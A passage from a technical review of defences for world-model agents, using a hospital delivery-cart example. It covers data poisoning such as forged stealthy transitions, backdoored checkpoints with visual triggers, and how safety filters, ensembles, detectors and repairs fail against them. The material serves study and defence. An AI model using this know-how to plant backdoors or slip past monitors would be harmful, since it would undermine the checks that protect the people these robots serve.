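### When the filter's model is wrong

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested what such filters do when their predictions fail because of ordinary errors or changes in conditions, rather than attacks. In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it travelled 1.5 times as fast as in the training data.

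Two existing filters, UNISafe and ACoFi, let the car crash despite their safeguards against model error. UNISafe compares the predictions of several networks and treats disagreement as a danger sign. The networks agreed, so the warning signal stayed low. ACoFi checks whether the filter's safety value is consistent with the value calculated one step later. Both values depended on the same wrong model, so they could be consistent and still be wrong.

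Cao and Bansal instead compare the predicted latent state with the one that the encoder infers from the next camera image. Their filter records these prediction errors, uses them to set a radius around the next prediction, and then uses the lowest safety value within that radius. In the slippery zone, the errors rose, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

They also tested the filters on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed movements known to succeed or fail and counted how many failures each filter prevented. When the camera images arrived late, the best alternative prevented half as many failures as the new filter. The extra calculation raised the time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, which was still fast enough for the robot.

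The accompanying theorem limits how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings for a simulated arm, the limit is a fraction 0.3 + 17/T of the steps, where T is the number of steps, and it holds with a probability of at least 95%. In a run of 100 steps, the error could therefore exceed the radius in up to 47% of steps without breaking the limit. Cao and Bansal say that their filter reacts to errors and offers no formal guarantee of safety. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts taking over.

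Such a filter could help the cart if it slid a little further than predicted at the top of the ramp, while it still had room to stop, but not if the crash were the first visible error. A backdoored encoder is a harder case because it also corrupts the "observed" latent state. In the attack by Riaño and colleagues, the false dynamics match the false encoding, so the prediction and the observation would largely agree while the trigger was in view. This is an inference from how the two methods work, since Cao and Bansal did not test a backdoored model.

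### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of designs with three parts: a world model, a safety specification that states what must not happen, and a verifier that produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and it always applies "with respect to the world model".

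For the cart, the specification might be a crash risk of at most 10% per trip. Given the poisoned model, a faultless verifier would prove that the ramp meets this specification. The proof would be valid, but it would be based on the model's 5% crash risk for the ramp, which is wrong for the real hospital.

The framework addresses this with a deliberately cautious model, which should cover every future effect that matters for the specification and, where feasible, allow for more outcomes than will occur. It can also consist of several models or a probability distribution over models. If the model put the ramp's crash risk anywhere between 5% and 35%, the verifier could not approve the ramp. But if an engineer derives that range from the poisoned log, the attacker can shift the whole range.

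### Harm bounds over several hypotheses

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) works out what a safety check can guarantee when it is unknown which of many hypotheses about the world is true. Each hypothesis starts with a prior weight, which changes as data arrive according to how well the hypothesis predicted them. The check discards hypotheses with very little weight and uses the remaining one that predicts the greatest chance of harm.

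This gives a valid limit on the true risk only if the check still considers the true hypothesis. The paper proves that it probably will. If the data come from the true hypothesis, the inverse of that hypothesis's weight doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis always keeps at least δ times its prior weight.

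Suppose the ramp's crash risk is either 30% or 5%, and each hypothesis starts with a weight of 50%. With δ = 0.1, there is at least a 90% chance that the true hypothesis's weight never falls below 5%. The hospital therefore discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below 4%. Its log contains 20 trips down the ramp, six of which ended in a crash. An attacker relabels five of the six crashes as safe trips.

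| | Honest log, 6 crashes in 20 | Altered log, 1 crash in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the 30% hypothesis | 99.8% | 1.8% |
| Weight of the 5% hypothesis | 0.2% | 98.2% |
| Highest risk among hypotheses above 4% | 30% | 5% |
| Decision with a 10% limit | Block | Approve |

The theorem assumes that the true hypothesis generated the data, but the attacker generated part of them, so this result doesn't contradict it. The check still makes the attack harder. If the attacker had changed only four crashes, the 30% hypothesis would have kept a weight of 13%, and the check would have blocked the ramp. With the same four changes, a check that used the weighted average of the two hypotheses would have predicted a risk of 8.2% and approved the ramp.

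The paper also gives a weaker bound that discards no hypotheses. In this example, the bound multiplies each hypothesis's weighted forecast by 20, so an action passes only if a hypothesis with nearly all the weight predicts a risk below about 0.5%. This tolerates more error but blocks many harmless actions.

A later design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to approximate such weighted beliefs about statements in ordinary language. A guardrail uses the network to estimate the probability p that an action will cause harm. It withholds the answer or action if the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), exceed the log-odds of harm from doing nothing by more than a set amount.

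This design partly protects against false documents because it records most text as a claim that someone made. A tampered manual would enter the data as "the manual states that deleted tables are recoverable", and the network would have to assess whether that is true. But direct measurements enter as facts, so a forged sensor log could get more trust than a forged manual. The paper specifies what sorting data into claims and facts must achieve but doesn't yet provide an algorithm for it.

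Bengio and colleagues require data that nobody has "adversarially curated". They also state that their safety argument is relative to what the data support, which may differ from the truth. Their proof relies on the idea that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that nothing in the training favours this. Poisoned data could introduce such coordinated errors, so the proof does not cover it.

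### Guardrails that simulate a computer agent's next action

An agent that operates a computer can cause harm that is invisible at first. For example, it might delete a log file that auditors will need next year. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, built a guardrail that forecasts such delayed effects with a language model:

1. Turn the organisation's safety documents into a list of rules.
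2. Give the predictor the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the recent steps, the plan and the rules.
3. Ask for two forecasts in words, one of the next screen and one of the action's later effect on the task.
4. Have the predictor list the rules that these outcomes would break, and convert the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is within the limit, carry out the action. Otherwise, explain the predicted harm to the agent and ask it to revise its plan and propose something else.

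They tested it on OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, and WASP, a set of web tasks with planted malicious instructions. HarmonyGuard, in the table, is a guardrail that judges actions without predicting their later effects.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm, rules followed | OS-Harm, task completed | WASP, rules followed | WASP, task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
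| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred did best on all four measures, but there is little evidence that it foresees delayed harm. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involved long-term risks. The agent followed the rules in 41 of them without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. Chen and colleagues list a 35% completion rate for these tasks, but they appear to have repeated the overall figure. Their other totals imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred and 10 without a guardrail.

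*SeerGuard* (2026) applies a similar design to phones, checking for harmful instructions and predicting what each action would do. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026) uses only the user's request, the current screen and the proposed action. It doesn't rely on a rollout, so an attacker can't mislead it through one, but it may approve an action whose harm appears later.

SafePred's threat model covers attackers who mislead the agent and mistakes the agent makes on its own, but not a corrupted predictor. In the tampered database manual example, the guardrail might forecast that someone could restore the deleted table, find no broken rule, and approve the deletion.

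### The closest thing to a direct attack

Imgrund and colleagues come closest to attacking a predictive check directly. They consider an agent that uses a language world model to predict what a terminal command would do, and runs the command only if the predicted result looks acceptable. An attacker who can influence the commands looks for ones whose effects the model will predict incorrectly. The two models they tested often made incorrect predictions about the test scripts, even though nobody had tampered with the models' weights.

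The models were particularly bad at predicting running time. When the team let each script run for up to an hour, both models underestimated the time in 95% of cases. Code World Model predicted less than a second for 90% of the scripts, but 21% of them were still running after an hour. A safety check that relied on these predictions could approve a command that ties up the machine.

Such a failure can happen without an attacker. In the paper's opening example, a clean-up command relies on a setting that specifies which folder to empty. The predictor treats the setting as present, as it would be on many systems. The setting is missing on the real machine, so the command deletes system programs.

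The team compared forecasts with results in a sandbox but did not measure how often a complete agent would approve a harmful command. It also exploited the ordinary errors of unpoisoned models. The claim that a poisoned predictor would let dangerous actions pass a check is therefore an inference, mostly from attacks on planners. Duan and colleagues changed which rollout a planner ranked first, and a check that used the same rollouts would rely on the same corrupted forecasts.

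The inference has a weak point, because changing a ranking can be easier than pushing a predicted risk below a limit. If two routes have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can reverse their order. An attacker who must also make a 30% risk appear to be below a 10% limit needs a much larger error. These checks could therefore stop some attacks that succeed against an unguarded planner, even when the checks and the planner use the same model.

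### Errors that planner and checker share

In engineering, a common-mode failure is a single fault that disables several safeguards at once. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that it can occur in systems that use the same data and internal representations both to predict futures and to evaluate them. They argue that a model's value as an evaluator depends on how independent it is of the system it evaluates.

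The table shows whether a checker is likely to repeat the planner's mistake. The entries are inferences from how the attacks work.

| Checker | Forged training records | Backdoored base checkpoint | Altered camera image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the planner's model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate model trained on the same records | Probably | No | Possibly |
| Separate training from the same base checkpoint | No | Probably | Possibly |
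| Separate model, records and camera | No | No | No |

Some evidence supports the two middle rows. The records that Hu and colleagues forged also seemed to harm a model with a different encoder, and Shuai and colleagues' driving module inherited false forecasts even though its training data was clean. Neither team tested a safety checker.

As with retrieved documents, a second model helps most if it is independent of the first. If an attacker has a 5% chance of corrupting each of two independent models, the chance that both are corrupt is only 0.25%. Training the planner's and checker's models separately does little good if most of the risk comes from a checkpoint they share. For example, if there is a 4% chance that the checkpoint is corrupt and a 1% chance that someone corrupts each model's later training, the chance that both models are corrupt is about 4%, assuming that the checkpoint's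 backdoor survives in each.

Even independent models can have the same blind spot. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) gave existing models the current scene and the path the car took just before a collision. The models rarely predicted the collision, even when it was imminent and the scene contained strong visual evidence of it, and predicted a harmless outcome instead. A safety check that relies on such a model can't tell a dangerous path from a cautious one.

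Parmar expects a model's errors to matter most in rare, safety-critical situations that its training data seldom include. If ordinary driving records contain few crashes, a second model trained on a different company's records could easily make the same error. Using a second model from a different supplier protects against a poisoned file, but not against errors caused by situations missing from every supplier's data.

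### Blocking safe actions

A check that blocked every action would never approve a harmful one, but it would also stop an agent from doing useful work, such as delivering medicine to a ward. In the SafePred tests, adding a general safety prompt led the agent to follow the rules in all 44 tasks with long-term risks, but the agent completed only one of them.

False alarms also accumulate. SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions in recorded web tasks, and the best competing guardrail wrongly flagged 2.5%. If errors were independent, an agent taking 20 safe actions would have a 60% chance of at least one false alarm with SafePred and a 40% chance with the other guardrail. A false alarm doesn't necessarily end the task, because SafePred asks the agent to try again. But when Chen and colleagues used weaker language models as the predictor, some treated reasonable exploration as dangerous.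 In one case, the agent's completion rate on OS-Harm fell to 19%, from 22% without a guardrail.

Safety checks can also stop robots from finishing their tasks. In Cao and Bansal's simulated arm task, UNISafe had the fewest failures when conditions changed, but it often left the robot stalled because it treated unfamiliar states as unsafe. Cao and Bansal's own filter also left more tasks unfinished under those conditions. They point out that an unfinished task is usually less serious than an irreversible failure. But stopping may also be harmful when a robot is a hospital cart carrying urgent medicine.

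An attacker could exploit this caution. If the cart's model falsely predicted a 12% chance of a crash in the corridor, the 10% limit would block the corridor. The check would also block the ramp, based on an accurate forecast, so the cart would stand still.

Liu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a check blocks safe actions as well as how often it approves actions that turn out to be unsafe. The second measurement requires the predicted risk, the check's decision and the actual outcome, and they found no public benchmark that records all three together. False alarms are harder to measure in normal use, because nobody finds out what a blocked action would have done. Cao and Bansal's tomato test avoids this problem by replaying movements whose outcomes the team already knew, so they could count both the failures each filter prevented and the successes it spoiled.

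## Detecting and repairing a compromised world model

A safety check that uses the planner's model relies on the same false forecasts, so it is better to find the tampering earlier. The hospital can screen its logs before training, limit the influence of suspicious records during training, inspect and repair a checkpoint before installing it, and watch for a trigger while the cart is running.

### Screening records before training

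A simple screen needs a reference model that the developer trusts. For each logged transition (s, a, s′), the developer computes the residual and flags the record if it exceeds a threshold:

e(s, a, s′) = ‖s′ − P_ref(s, a)‖

If the reference model predicts that the cart will slide four metres on the wet ramp, a record of it stopping within half a metre would stand out.

The forgeries in SWAAP, the data-poisoning attack by Hu and colleagues, are subtler because a penalty keeps each one about as far from the true next state as the reference model's prediction is. If that distance is d, the forged record's residual can be at most 2d, because the prediction and the forgery are each d away from the true next state. The residuals of clean records also vary, so a threshold low enough to catch such a forgery would also flag many clean records.

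On ten of the twelve tasks, SWAAP raised the log's average relative residual by 0.002 or less. These averages include the 90% of records that the attacker left alone, so they understate the change in the altered records. On cheetah-run, the average rose from 0.028 to 0.034, which means the residuals of the altered records rose by about 0.06 on average. A developer who looked at individual records might notice an increase of that size.

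Less careful forgeries are easier to find. Hu and colleagues also tried an attack on the push task that simply moved each recorded outcome towards a state of lower value. The stronger version of this attack raised the average residual from 0.080 to 0.098, whereas SWAAP raised it only to 0.081 and did slightly more damage.

### Adding up small deviations

A developer can also look for a run of residuals that are each only slightly too large. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total S:

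S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − m − κ)

Here x_t is the residual at step t, m is the median residual in clean data, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The detector flags a recorded run if S ever exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the cart's median residual is 10 centimetres, the allowance is 2 and the threshold is 10. Four residuals of 15 centimetres in a row bring the total to 3, 6, 9 and then 12, and the fourth triggers an alarm. If only every tenth residual is 15 and the rest are 10, the total rises to 3 and falls back to zero before the next large residual. CUSUM is therefore good at detecting sustained deviations but poor at detecting scattered ones.

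Hu and colleagues set the threshold to flag about 5% of clean runs. The table shows how well the detector worked as the attacker gave more weight to stealth. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Weight on stealth | AUC | Poisoned runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Low | 0.864 | 20 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Push | Medium | 0.550 | 4 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Push | High | 0.509 | 4 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
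| Humanoid-walk | Low | 0.665 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Humanoid-walk | Medium | 0.530 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Humanoid-walk | High | 0.520 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

When the attack put a low weight on stealth, the detector missed most of the poisoned push runs. It still raised 20 alarms where a developer would expect about three, which would be a good reason to reject the whole log. When the weight was medium or high, the number of alarms was practically normal. The humanoid-walk samples are too small to show much.

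The test favoured the attacker in one respect, because the defender's reference model was the same pretrained model that the attacker used to judge how conspicuous a forgery would be. A reference model that the attacker had never seen might do better, but Hu and colleagues did not test one.

With any reference model, unpoisoned records can also have large residuals, because developers fine-tune a model to teach it something new. If the hospital has just resurfaced its ramp, for example, accurate records from the ramp will have large residuals.

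### Discarding the worst-fitting records

TRIM, a robust training method, reduces the influence of suspicious records without deciding which ones are forged. It repeatedly sets aside a fixed share of the records, those with the largest residuals, and trains on the rest.

Hu and colleagues used TRIM to discard 20% of the humanoid-walk records. The poisoned agent's return was 183 with TRIM, compared with 521 without it. They suspect that the forged records led TRIM to remove genuine ones. Something similar could happen with the cart. If the reference model predicts that the cart will stop quickly on the ramp, TRIM will discard genuine records of long slides because they fit the model badly, and keep the forged records of quick stops that match it.

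If all 1,000 discarded records were honest, the forged share would rise from 10% to 12.5%. That increase seems too small to explain the result, since the return was still 317 when Hu and colleagues forged 20% of the records and did not use TRIM. Another reason may be that a record's influence on the model grows with its residual, so the honest records that fit worst would have corrected the model most.

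The size of the effect is uncertain because both returns varied by more than 300 points from episode to episode. But TRIM also lowered the return, from 727 to 599, when the attacker copied the harmful model's predictions directly into the log.

### Checking the model after fine-tuning

The poisoned model may be easier to spot than the forged data. On four of the twelve tasks, SWAAP at least doubled the model's relative prediction error in the real environment. But on dog-run, where the attack did the most damage, the error rose by only about a quarter.

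Hu and colleagues measured these errors while the poisoned agent was acting, and note that harm may occur before anyone notices. A hospital could instead test each updated model on a protected set of recorded trips before installing it. This test might reveal less, because a poisoned agent can wander into unfamiliar states where its model is worse, and ordinary recorded trips would not include them.

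### Auditing a downloaded checkpoint

A hospital that downloads a checkpoint usually has no training log to screen. It can test the model on clean data, but a backdoor may be in what Liu and colleagues call the "dormancy" phase during the test.

Riaño and colleagues compared four backdoored world models with seven clean ones they had trained independently. They measured how accurately each model reconstructed images and predicted the next one, and how well its predicted latent states matched those inferred from new images. One backdoored model was clearly worse than the clean ones, but the other three were within the clean models' normal range on every measure.

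The median backdoored model had a next-image error 12% higher than the median clean one, but error also varied among the clean models. In seven-step rollouts, a backdoored model drifted slightly more than its clean counterpart. A buyer couldn't make this comparison, because the supplier wouldn't provide the clean counterpart. The audit included only four backdoored models, which is too few to estimate a detection rate reliably. A supplier can also choose which model to publish.

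A more direct test is to search for the trigger. Riaño and colleagues adapted DECREE, a scanner for image encoders, which looks for a small change to the input that sends many different images to nearly the same latent state. When they gave the scanner the latent state the attacker had chosen, it completely separated the backdoored models from the clean ones. The match with that state was 0.51 to 0.89 for backdoored models and 0.03 to 0.20 for clean ones.

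A real buyer wouldn't know the attacker's chosen state. Without it, the scanner could measure only how closely the images clustered. Those scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.95 for backdoored models and from 0.28 to 0.95 for clean ones, so no threshold would catch every backdoored model without rejecting some clean ones.

### Repairing a checkpoint

If the hospital can't tell whether a checkpoint has a backdoor, it could try to remove one anyway. Riaño and colleagues tested four repairs that need only clean data:

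- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on clean data.
- **Fine-pruning** switches off the units that are least active on clean data, then fine-tunes the model.
- **Adversarial neuron pruning** looks for units whose disturbance most increases the error on clean data, and switches those off.
- **Distillation** fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to match the copy's internal patterns.

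The table shows performance without and with the trigger. "Controlled steps" are triggered steps where the agent's action closely followed the attacker's target.

| Repair | Reacher, success rate | Reacher, controlled steps | Walker, return | Walker, controlled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% → 10.6% | 95% | 961 → 42 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 81% → 8% | 39% | 946 → 24 | 100% |
| Fine-pruning, 10% | 82% → 7% | 39% | 947 → 42 | 100% |
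| Adversarial pruning, 10% | 80% → 3% | 86% | 564 → 10 | 0% |
| Adversarial pruning, 20% | 77% → 5% | 62% | 920 → 22 | 0% |
| Adversarial pruning, 80% | 32% → 16% | 23% | 197 → 6 | 0% |
| Distillation | 67% → 5% | 27% | 953 → 42 | 100% |

Fine-tuning more than halved the attacker's control of the Reacher arm, but the arm still almost always failed when the trigger appeared. On the Walker, adversarial pruning of 20% of the units ended the attacker's precise control and preserved most of the normal return, but the trigger still made the Walker fail. A hospital that measured only how closely the cart followed the attacker's command could wrongly conclude that this repair had worked.

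The red patch itself causes some of the remaining failure on Reacher. It lowers even a clean model's success rate to 52%, but the repaired models reached 16% at most. On the Walker, the patch alone does no harm, so the failure comes from the backdoor.

The repairs fail largely because the clean images do not contain the trigger. Fine-tuning may still weaken the backdoor by accident, and larger changes to the weights are more likely to remove it.

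### How much performance a repair costs

Riaño and colleagues therefore repeated the fine-tuning on the Walker with larger training steps. They fine-tuned a clean model in the same way, then trained a new actor in each model. The table shows the returns with and without the trigger.

| Clean data | Size of training steps | Backdoored model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | Small | 952 → 17 | 957 → 955 |
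| Full set | 10 times larger | 811 → 65 | 863 → 846 |
| Full set | 30 times larger | 648 → 670 | 156 → 121 |
| Limited set | Small | 964 → 49 | 957 → 954 |
| Limited set | 10 times larger | 959 → 120 | 890 → 865 |
| Limited set | 30 times larger | 52 → 59 | 51 → 43 |

Only the largest steps removed the difference between the two returns. With the full data set, they reduced the backdoored model's normal return by about a third, and with limited data they left the model almost useless. Even the result with the full data set may have been luck, because the same treatment reduced the clean model's return to 156.

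The hospital would see only the returns without the trigger, so it would choose the small training steps, which preserve performance but leave the backdoor in place.

### Repairs tested on TrojanWorld

Huang and colleagues tested three defences against TrojanWorld, their magenta-ball backdoor, using DreamerV3 on Finger Spin. The defences were fine-pruning and adapted versions of SHINE and Neural Cleanse. SHINE identifies the features behind the agent's decisions and retrains the agent to rely less on suspicious ones. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger, then filters inputs that resemble it.

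For comparison, the unmodified agent's action error on this task is about 0.92.

| Defence | Return without ball | Loss of return with ball | Action error, ball visible | Action error, ball gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 654 | 50% | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| Fine-pruning, 5% | 646 | 31% | 0.025 | 0.395 |
| Fine-pruning, 15% | 614 | 28% | 0.026 | 0.534 |
| SHINE | 438 | 54% | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| Neural Cleanse | 653 | 50% | 0.019 | 0.007 |

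Fine-pruning had a different effect here than on Reacher. The attacker kept almost perfect control while the ball was visible but lost some of it once the ball had gone, so the agent recovered part of its performance. SHINE reduced the agent's normal return by a third without weakening the attack. Neural Cleanse changed almost nothing.

These results come from a single task. Huang and colleagues also had to adapt the defences, because Neural Cleanse was designed for image classifiers and SHINE for agents whose policy contains the backdoor. A defence designed for world models might do better.

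### Detecting the trigger while the agent runs

The hospital could also leave the checkpoint as it is and look for triggers in the camera images. Riaño and colleagues tested STRIP, a detector from image classification that looks for images with an unusually strong influence on the model's output:

1. Blend the new image with each of eight clean images, in equal parts.
2. Run the planner on every blend.
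3. Compare the first actions of the resulting plans. If they are nearly identical, flag the image.

When the detector blends an ordinary corridor image with eight different scenes, the agent's actions vary. A red trigger patch may stay visible in all eight blends and produce the same hard left turn each time. The detector's AUC was 1.00 for the patch but only 0.72 for a trigger made of noise over the whole image, because blending weakened the noise too much.

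The detector has to run the planner nine times per decision, once for the original image and once for each of the eight blends. At DINO-WM's 53 seconds per plan, each decision would take about eight minutes. More hardware could run the blends in parallel, but Riaño and colleagues consider the method impractical for real-time control.

They then compared the encoder's latent states instead of the planner's actions. This version needs no rollouts, takes far less computation and had an AUC of 1.00 for both triggers. It is the only one of these defences they designed around how their world-model backdoor works. However, an attack they adapted to this detector reduced its performance to chance.

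### False alarms and late alarms

A detector with an AUC of 1.00 in a test could still raise many false alarms in a hospital. A cart that makes ten decisions per second makes 36,000 per hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 36 alarms per hour. Even if a test on 1,000 independent clean images produced no false alarms, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate would be 0.3%. Many alarms would probably come in clusters, because consecutive images look alike, but the cart would still have to respond to them.

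A monitor that compares each prediction with the next observation, as Cao and Bansal's filter does, can't prevent the first bad action, and a backdoored encoder may hide the mismatch even afterwards. The comparison is impossible during training in imagination because no real observation follows an imagined step, so DreamerV3's actor could learn the attacker's action from thousands of false rollouts that the monitor can't check. Even if an alarm came in time, the cart would need a safe fallback, because it can't stop choosing actions while it is moving.

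### Defences for backdoored policies

More defences exist for agents whose policy contains the backdoor. *PolicyGuard* (2026) learns a model of an agent's normal behaviour and flags individual steps where that model is unusually uncertain. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) looks for shifts in the distribution of the agent's actions and suppresses suspicious actions.

Both methods rely on observing behaviour, so they could in principle also be used to monitor an agent with a backdoored world model. But they would be less useful if the attacker wanted the agent to take an ordinary action at the wrong moment, such as a left turn that the cart makes every day at another junction.

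*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for triggers before deployment by trying many sequences of events in a simulator to find ones that make the agent fail. At run time, it replans when it detects such a sequence. In a simulated contest between two humanoids, it raised a backdoored agent's win rate from 35% to 53%.

The method tolerates moderate errors in the simulator, but a hospital couldn't use the suspect world model as the simulator and would need one from another source. The attacker's action would look safe in the suspect model, so the search might find no failure and the replanning might choose the same action again.

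Wang and colleagues note that existing defences were not designed for the complete loop in which a world-model agent predicts, acts and learns. The teams behind SWAAP, the checkpoint backdoors and TrojanWorld also chose and adapted the defences they tested, so a specialist in defence might get better results. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger detectors might find their forgeries. However, a detector that succeeds in such tests against an attacker who ignores it might still fail against one who knows it is there.

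The repairs are also untested on world models with billions of parameters. Fine-tuning such a model is expensive, and a hospital might be able to update only a small part of it. If the backdoor were in the part the hospital couldn't update, the repairs might not produce even the limited improvements seen on Reacher.

### Recording where data and weights come from

Shinohara and colleagues proved that inspecting a log's contents can't always expose a forgery. Provenance records, which show where the data came from and who has handled them, add information that the contents lack.

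Publishers can sign checkpoints the way they sign ordinary software. They compute a short fingerprint of the file, which changes if anyone alters even one weight, and sign it with a secret key. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), which deals with models that write code, recommends signing and recording both weights and training data so that users can verify exactly which checkpoint they are running.

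*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes extending the chain to fine-tuned models. Each new version would carry a signed link to the verified version it came from, and systems would not run unsigned files. The working prototype protects only a single stored checkpoint.

A signature would stop someone from replacing the hospital's checkpoint on a download site, but it would not stop the attack that Riaño and colleagues studied, because there the supplier is the attacker and can sign the backdoored file. The records would still help after someone discovered the backdoor, by showing which other models came from the same checkpoint.

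Signed logs could be more effective against SWAAP, which in most experiments alters stored latent states rather than camera images. If each cart signed its images as it recorded them, the hospital could run the images through the encoder again and compare the results with the stored states. A mismatch would expose the forgery, even if the altered states looked natural. This check would fail if the attacker controlled the cart's camera or signing key.

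Wang and colleagues recommend recording the origin of every training item and keeping new data in separate, versioned stores, so developers can quarantine suspicious records and return to an earlier version. They caution that provenance alone does not prevent attacks.

Tampering is harder to undo in weights than in data, because no single weight corresponds to a particular forged record. If the hospital fine-tunes its model every night and learns that someone began altering the logs 30 days ago, it has to go back to the checkpoint from before the tampering and repeat the fine-tuning with the records it still trusts.

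## Planning safely with a model that may be wrong

Neither Riaño and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues found a reliable repair, so a hospital may have to use a model it can't fully trust. The hospital can still limit the damage by allowing for wrong forecasts when it plans, or by making the cart's safety depend less on them.

### Choosing the best worst case

An ordinary planner trusts a single estimate of the dynamics. A robust planner considers a set of possible dynamics and picks the policy whose worst result over that set is best. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed the theory. The value that the planner can count on from state s is:

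V(s) = maxₐ min_{P ∈ U(s, a)} [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′)V(s′) ]

U(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions that the planner considers possible after taking action a in state s. The planner chooses the action, and an imaginary opponent chooses the most damaging distribution in the set. Iyengar proved that the planner can validly calculate its plan step by step if the set is "rectangular", which means that the opponent can choose separately for each state and action. Nilim and El Ghaoui show in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that this calculation takes little more computing than ordinary planning. If the set is a list of K candidate distributions, the calculation takes about K times as much computing as ordinary planning.

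In the two-route example, the corridor is worth 9 points and the ramp is worth 12 − 32p, where p is the chance of a crash. The poisoned model puts p at 5%. If the planner allows for p being up to m higher than that, the ramp's worst-case value is 10.4 − 32m. This falls below 9 when m reaches 4.4 percentage points, so a margin of that size is enough to keep the planner in the corridor, even though the model's true error is 25 percentage points.

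This caution lowers the planner's average score when the ramp is safe. If the true chance of a crash is 2% and the model predicts it correctly, the ramp is worth 11.36 points. A planner with a margin of 10 percentage points assumes a 12% chance and values the ramp at 8.16, so it takes the corridor and loses an average of 2.36 points per trip.

### How wide the set should be

The margin of 4.4 percentage points works because it applies only to the ramp. If a crash in the corridor would also lose 20 points, and the planner allows the same error m for both routes, the corridor's worst case is 9 − 29m and the ramp stays ahead until m reaches 47 percentage points. But at about 33 percentage points, both routes already look worse than waiting at the junction, so the cart would stop making deliveries without ever preferring the corridor.

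The margin therefore has to be wider for doubtful forecasts than for well-supported ones, and it is usually set from the data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses the observed history to build a region that contains the true dynamics with a chosen probability. Nilim and El Ghaoui describe one such region, the set of all distributions p with D(f‖p) ≤ γ. Here f is the distribution of recorded outcomes, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly p fits the records, and γ is a tolerance, not the discount factor. At 95% confidence, γ is about 1.92 divided by the number of records.

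An attacker who alters the records also moves the region. The table shows this method applied to two logs in which the attacker has lowered the ramp's recorded crash rate from 30% to 5%. The corridor's value is treated as known.

| Altered log | Highest crash chance in the region | Ramp's worst case | Chosen route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 crash in 20 trips | 20.2% | 5.5 | Corridor |
| 20 crashes in 400 trips | 7.4% | 9.6 | Ramp |

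Neither region contains the true 30%. The short log protects the cart only because it leaves so much uncertainty, so collecting more data through the same compromised channel removes that protection.

Rectangular sets can also be too cautious. They let the opponent make every floor in the building slippery at once, which an attacker with access to a tenth of the log could hardly do. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that the usual rectangular set can be strictly more conservative than one that links the possible errors. A planner could use such links if, for example, all the ramps were known to have the same flooring.

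Robust planning was designed for an environment that differs from the one the data came from. *ORVIT* (2025) distinguishes this problem from learning on corrupt data, and treats the two as not directly comparable.

### Pessimism and ensembles

A neural world model has no table of counts, so developers need another way to estimate which forecasts are doubtful. Many train an ensemble, a group of models that start from different random weights, and treat disagreement among their forecasts as a warning. The UNISafe filter does this. A pessimistic planner then lowers the value of any plan on which the models disagree, or uses the least favorable forecast.

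Suppose that the log contains few trips on the ramp, so five models disagree about the chance of a crash there, putting it at 2%, 10%, 18%, 25% and 40%. A planner that uses the highest figure values the ramp at −0.8 and avoids it. If the models have all learned from many of the same forged records, they might instead predict 4%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 6%. Using the highest figure, the planner then values the ramp at 10.1 and takes it.

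*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes uncertainty sets built from ensembles as conservative where data are scarce and responsive where they are plentiful. That is sensible with genuine data, but it helps an attacker who can supply many consistent forgeries. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends dynamics models that estimate their own uncertainty as a defence against poisoning. This is reasonable against sparse or inconsistent forgeries, but less so against forgeries that all the models can fit.

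The members of an ensemble can agree on a planted error, as experiments with image classifiers show. A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees that are trained on overlapping samples of the same data and vote on the answer. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a backdoor in a forest that recognised handwritten digits worked every time at all three poisoning rates tested, while ordinary accuracy stayed close to normal. Before the attack, the forest had been the most accurate of the classifiers. World models may behave differently, but an ensemble of them would also learn from shared records, and the same concern applies if its members share a backdoored checkpoint.

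### What theory guarantees when the data are corrupt

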